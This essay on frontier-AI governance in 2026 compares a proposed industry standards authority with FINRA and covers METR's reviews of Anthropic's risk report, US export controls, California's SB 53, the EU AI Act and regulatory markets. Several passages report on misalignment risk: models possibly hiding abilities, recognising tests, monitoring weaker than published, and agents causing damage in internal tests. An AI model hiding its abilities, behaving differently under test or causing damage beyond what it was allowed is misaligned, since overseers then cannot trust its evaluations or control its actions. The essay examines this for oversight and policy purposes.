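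The three companies took their plan from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, nonprofit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes conduct rules, examines firms and licenses the people who sell investments. Its members pay for it. But it is a much stronger body than the plan for AI describes:

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
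|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join | No law requires anyone to join, and the founders have not settled the membership rules |
| Power to punish | Fines, suspensions, expulsion of firms and lifetime bans for individuals | Not yet set out |
| Public supervision | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules, inspects it and can overturn its penalties | None |

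FINRA's power to punish depends on the law that makes membership compulsory. In 2021 it fined the share-trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. Robinhood could not respond by leaving, because a brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to serve the public. An AI company that disliked a penalty from the Standards Authority could leave and keep selling its models.

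SEC supervision protects FINRA's members as well as investors. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded an authority without similar supervision, a small AI developer it penalised might reasonably suspect its competitors of using safety rules against it.

Even the full arrangement can fail. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA, and neither FINRA nor the SEC discovered his fraud before he confessed in December 2008. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the success of a FINRA-style body for AI will depend on its design.

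Meta and many open-model developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, because the authority would cover only models above a capability threshold that it has yet to define. Some people in the industry worry that the authority could become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little say in the standards.

The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). As of early December they had not announced a launch, a chief executive or any enforcement powers. The working group had discussed several well-known people for senior posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as a possible leader and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, but had not approached all of them. Appointing Barnes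 could create a conflict of interest, since METR reviews AI companies and might seek certification from the authority.

### What an outside reviewer can see

METR's recent work at Anthropic gives the best idea of what the accord's auditors might achieve. Part of the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

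Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in a series of numbered claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities from the company, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that Anthropic has missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. If Anthropic has missed it, the report judges the company's safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists weaknesses, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

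Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material Anthropic withheld from the public. They could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, but could not inspect the models, repeat the tests or search Anthropic's records for evidence it had left out.

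Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

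Readers who saw only the headline would have learned that an outside reviewer agreed with Anthropic. The reviewer's reasons are less reassuring, because limited capability protects people only until the next model or the one after. An auditor under the accord could reach a similar conclusion, and the company could truthfully announce that it had passed.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR says the company's feedback led only to minor changes and did not change the conclusions. But readers know this only because METR told them, and if a company vetoed a harsher review, the public might never find out.

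Anthropic has since given reviewers more access. On October 15, it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company computers and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

However, Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential details. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that the reviewers could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence was open to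 interpretation, so other experts might have read it differently.

METR therefore gained access but could publish less of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic's reason is understandable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify the race that worries both organisations. A public agency with security-cleared staff could read the same evidence and check METR's interpretation without publishing it, but no agency has that role.

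Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for models that can automate AI research, and whether a model has crossed it affects the company's obligations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but disagrees about the threshold, calling it plausible that the models had already crossed it. METR could publish its disagreement but had no power to overrule the company.

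### Four kinds of government backing

Governments already back voluntary practice in several ways. Four of them show how much the backing can differ.

| | What turns a promise into a duty | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing before release | Nothing | None | Voluntary framework in operation, details secret |
| US export controls | An order from the Commerce Department | Fines, or prison for wilful violations | Used once to force models off the market, since restored |
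| California's SB 53 | The company's own published framework | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | The Act's duties for models with "systemic risk" | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to enforce since August 2026 |

**Voluntary testing.** On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order explicitly creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement (Built In, *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*), so a company could decline to take part, or take part and ignore the results.

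The credibility of the government's tests depends on who runs them. The Commerce Department houses the centre responsible for much of this work, which it has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns about the centre's independence, because a tester who answers to politicians may come under pressure to favour one company or obstruct another. The same month, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders cannot check how it treats different developers.

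**Export controls.** The government can also use much stronger powers than those in the order. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims one.

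A company that wilfully breaks export-control law can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. Export-control law is the only one of the four mechanisms that has publicly forced a leading model off the market. But Congress wrote it to control exports, and it does not define a safe AI model. Without a published safety standard, developers cannot easily prepare to meet the government's requirements. The government could also use this power against a company for political reasons, and the public would have trouble distinguishing that from a decision about safety.

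California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes a company's own promises legally binding. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most heavily to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. They must also report on the risks of each new frontier model by the time they release it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

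Under the law, a company that published a strict framework and ignored it could face a penalty from the state's attorney general. This fills a gap left by the scorecards, which mostly measured whether companies had published something. But the company writes its own framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit.

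The law also covers fewer incidents than its name suggests. Developers must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Several parts of the definition require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers whether or not they have made voluntary commitments. If a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, its developer must test it, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act and show compliance by other means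 for the parts they did not sign.

Signing the code also makes vague duties more precise. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the code, a company has two days to make its first report if its model was involved in serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. These powers are only a few months old, so the Commission has had little time to show how it will use them.

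The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Beyond Training* describes a weakness in this kind of threshold. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, so an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴. Such a model would fall below both the European and the Californian thresholds. The Commission can designate a model below the European threshold as a systemic risk, but only after someone has identified it.

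*Beyond Training* also cites legal research concluding that the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, although nobody has worked out the resulting duties in detail. This matters because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused damage during internal tests.

### Private regulators with a public licence

*Regulatory Markets*, by legal scholar Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark, proposes a middle course between industry standards and ordinary regulation. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments have the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable but often lack the technical skill and speed to regulate AI in detail. They want governments to set the goals and private companies to compete to find the best way of reaching them.

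A government would define the results it wants, then license private regulators that could show they were able to achieve them. Every developer covered by the law would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch to another. The government would check the regulators' results and take away the licence of any that failed to maintain standards.

Red teaming is one of their examples. Suppose a government decides that an AI tutor may give dangerous advice in no more than one in 100,000 conversations about self-harm. One private regulator might hire clinicians to attack the tutor by hand. Another might build an automated attacker and a better grader. By the 3/*n* rule, either would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure to support the claim that the tutor meets the target, so a regulator that found a cheaper way to produce equally good evidence would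 attract customers. The government could leave the choice of method to the regulators, but it would have to check that the approved tutors met the target in real use.

The developer would have to choose a regulator, which the accord does not require, and obey that regulator's decisions. Today, an AI company can release a model despite an auditor's critical report.

Developers could shop for the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, because the banks that issued mortgage securities paid them for the ratings, and many highly rated securities later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's power to revoke regulators' licences to prevent such leniency.

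That power would be weaker in a market with few customers. Suppose a private regulator has *n* clients that pay equal fees, and one threatens to leave unless the regulator approves a weak model. If the regulator refuses, it loses 1/*n* of its revenue. If it approves the model, there is a probability *q* that the government finds out and revokes its licence, and it loses all of its revenue. Refusing is the better choice only if *q* is greater than 1/*n*. The government therefore has to catch more than 5% of improper approvals if the regulator has 20 clients, and more than a third if it has three. There are only a few frontier developers, so a government would need to watch their regulators very closely.

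The proposal also works better for kinds of harm that have already happened, because a government can count accidents or complaints and compare the regulators' records. To compare how well regulators prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, it would have to judge their methods, which requires much of the expertise that governments lack.

### Self-policing or binding rules

Outsiders have difficulty auditing AI models, partly because they lack access. Supporters of self-regulation argue that outsiders cannot do it well, and Trump told reporters after signing the accord that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". But METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's case from a single document, and six METR staff can now examine the company's systems from inside.

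A better argument for voluntary rules is that they can change quickly and that no federal law is close. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, and that agreement remained "elusive". If Congress cannot pass a law, an accord with auditors and deadlines is better than one without them. Companies may also be more willing to accept an experiment they can abandon if it fails.

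But critics doubt that companies will police themselves when it hurts their commercial interests. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers would reduce the risks to Americans. Bill Gates also called self-regulation insufficient. The events of 2026 support these critics, since OpenAI's executives had put release dates ahead of employees' concerns even though the company already had a safety framework and a board committee.

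AI companies can be held liable without a new federal law, and courts are beginning to test this. In a California class action over the Hugging Face breach, plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating the state's computer-fraud law. Anthropic warned investors before its planned share sale that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". That uncertainty gives companies some reason to be careful, but they still do not know which precautions would be enough.

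By December industry and its critics were less clearly divided. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, describes Amodei's proposal for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits by evaluators working inside the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or a release. OpenAI's leaders said developers should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems.

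Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to a standards authority that the leading companies would found without government supervision. Legislators can exempt small firms, as California did with its revenue threshold, whereas rivals have no vote in a private working group.

Amodei's proposal settles who can stop a release, which the accord leaves open, but it would also give a great deal of power to whoever runs the agency. A government that had removed Anthropic's models from the market under an export law, and kept the details of its testing framework secret, would need to publish its criteria, allow appeals and use testers who do not report to the White House before companies or the public had good reason to trust its decisions.
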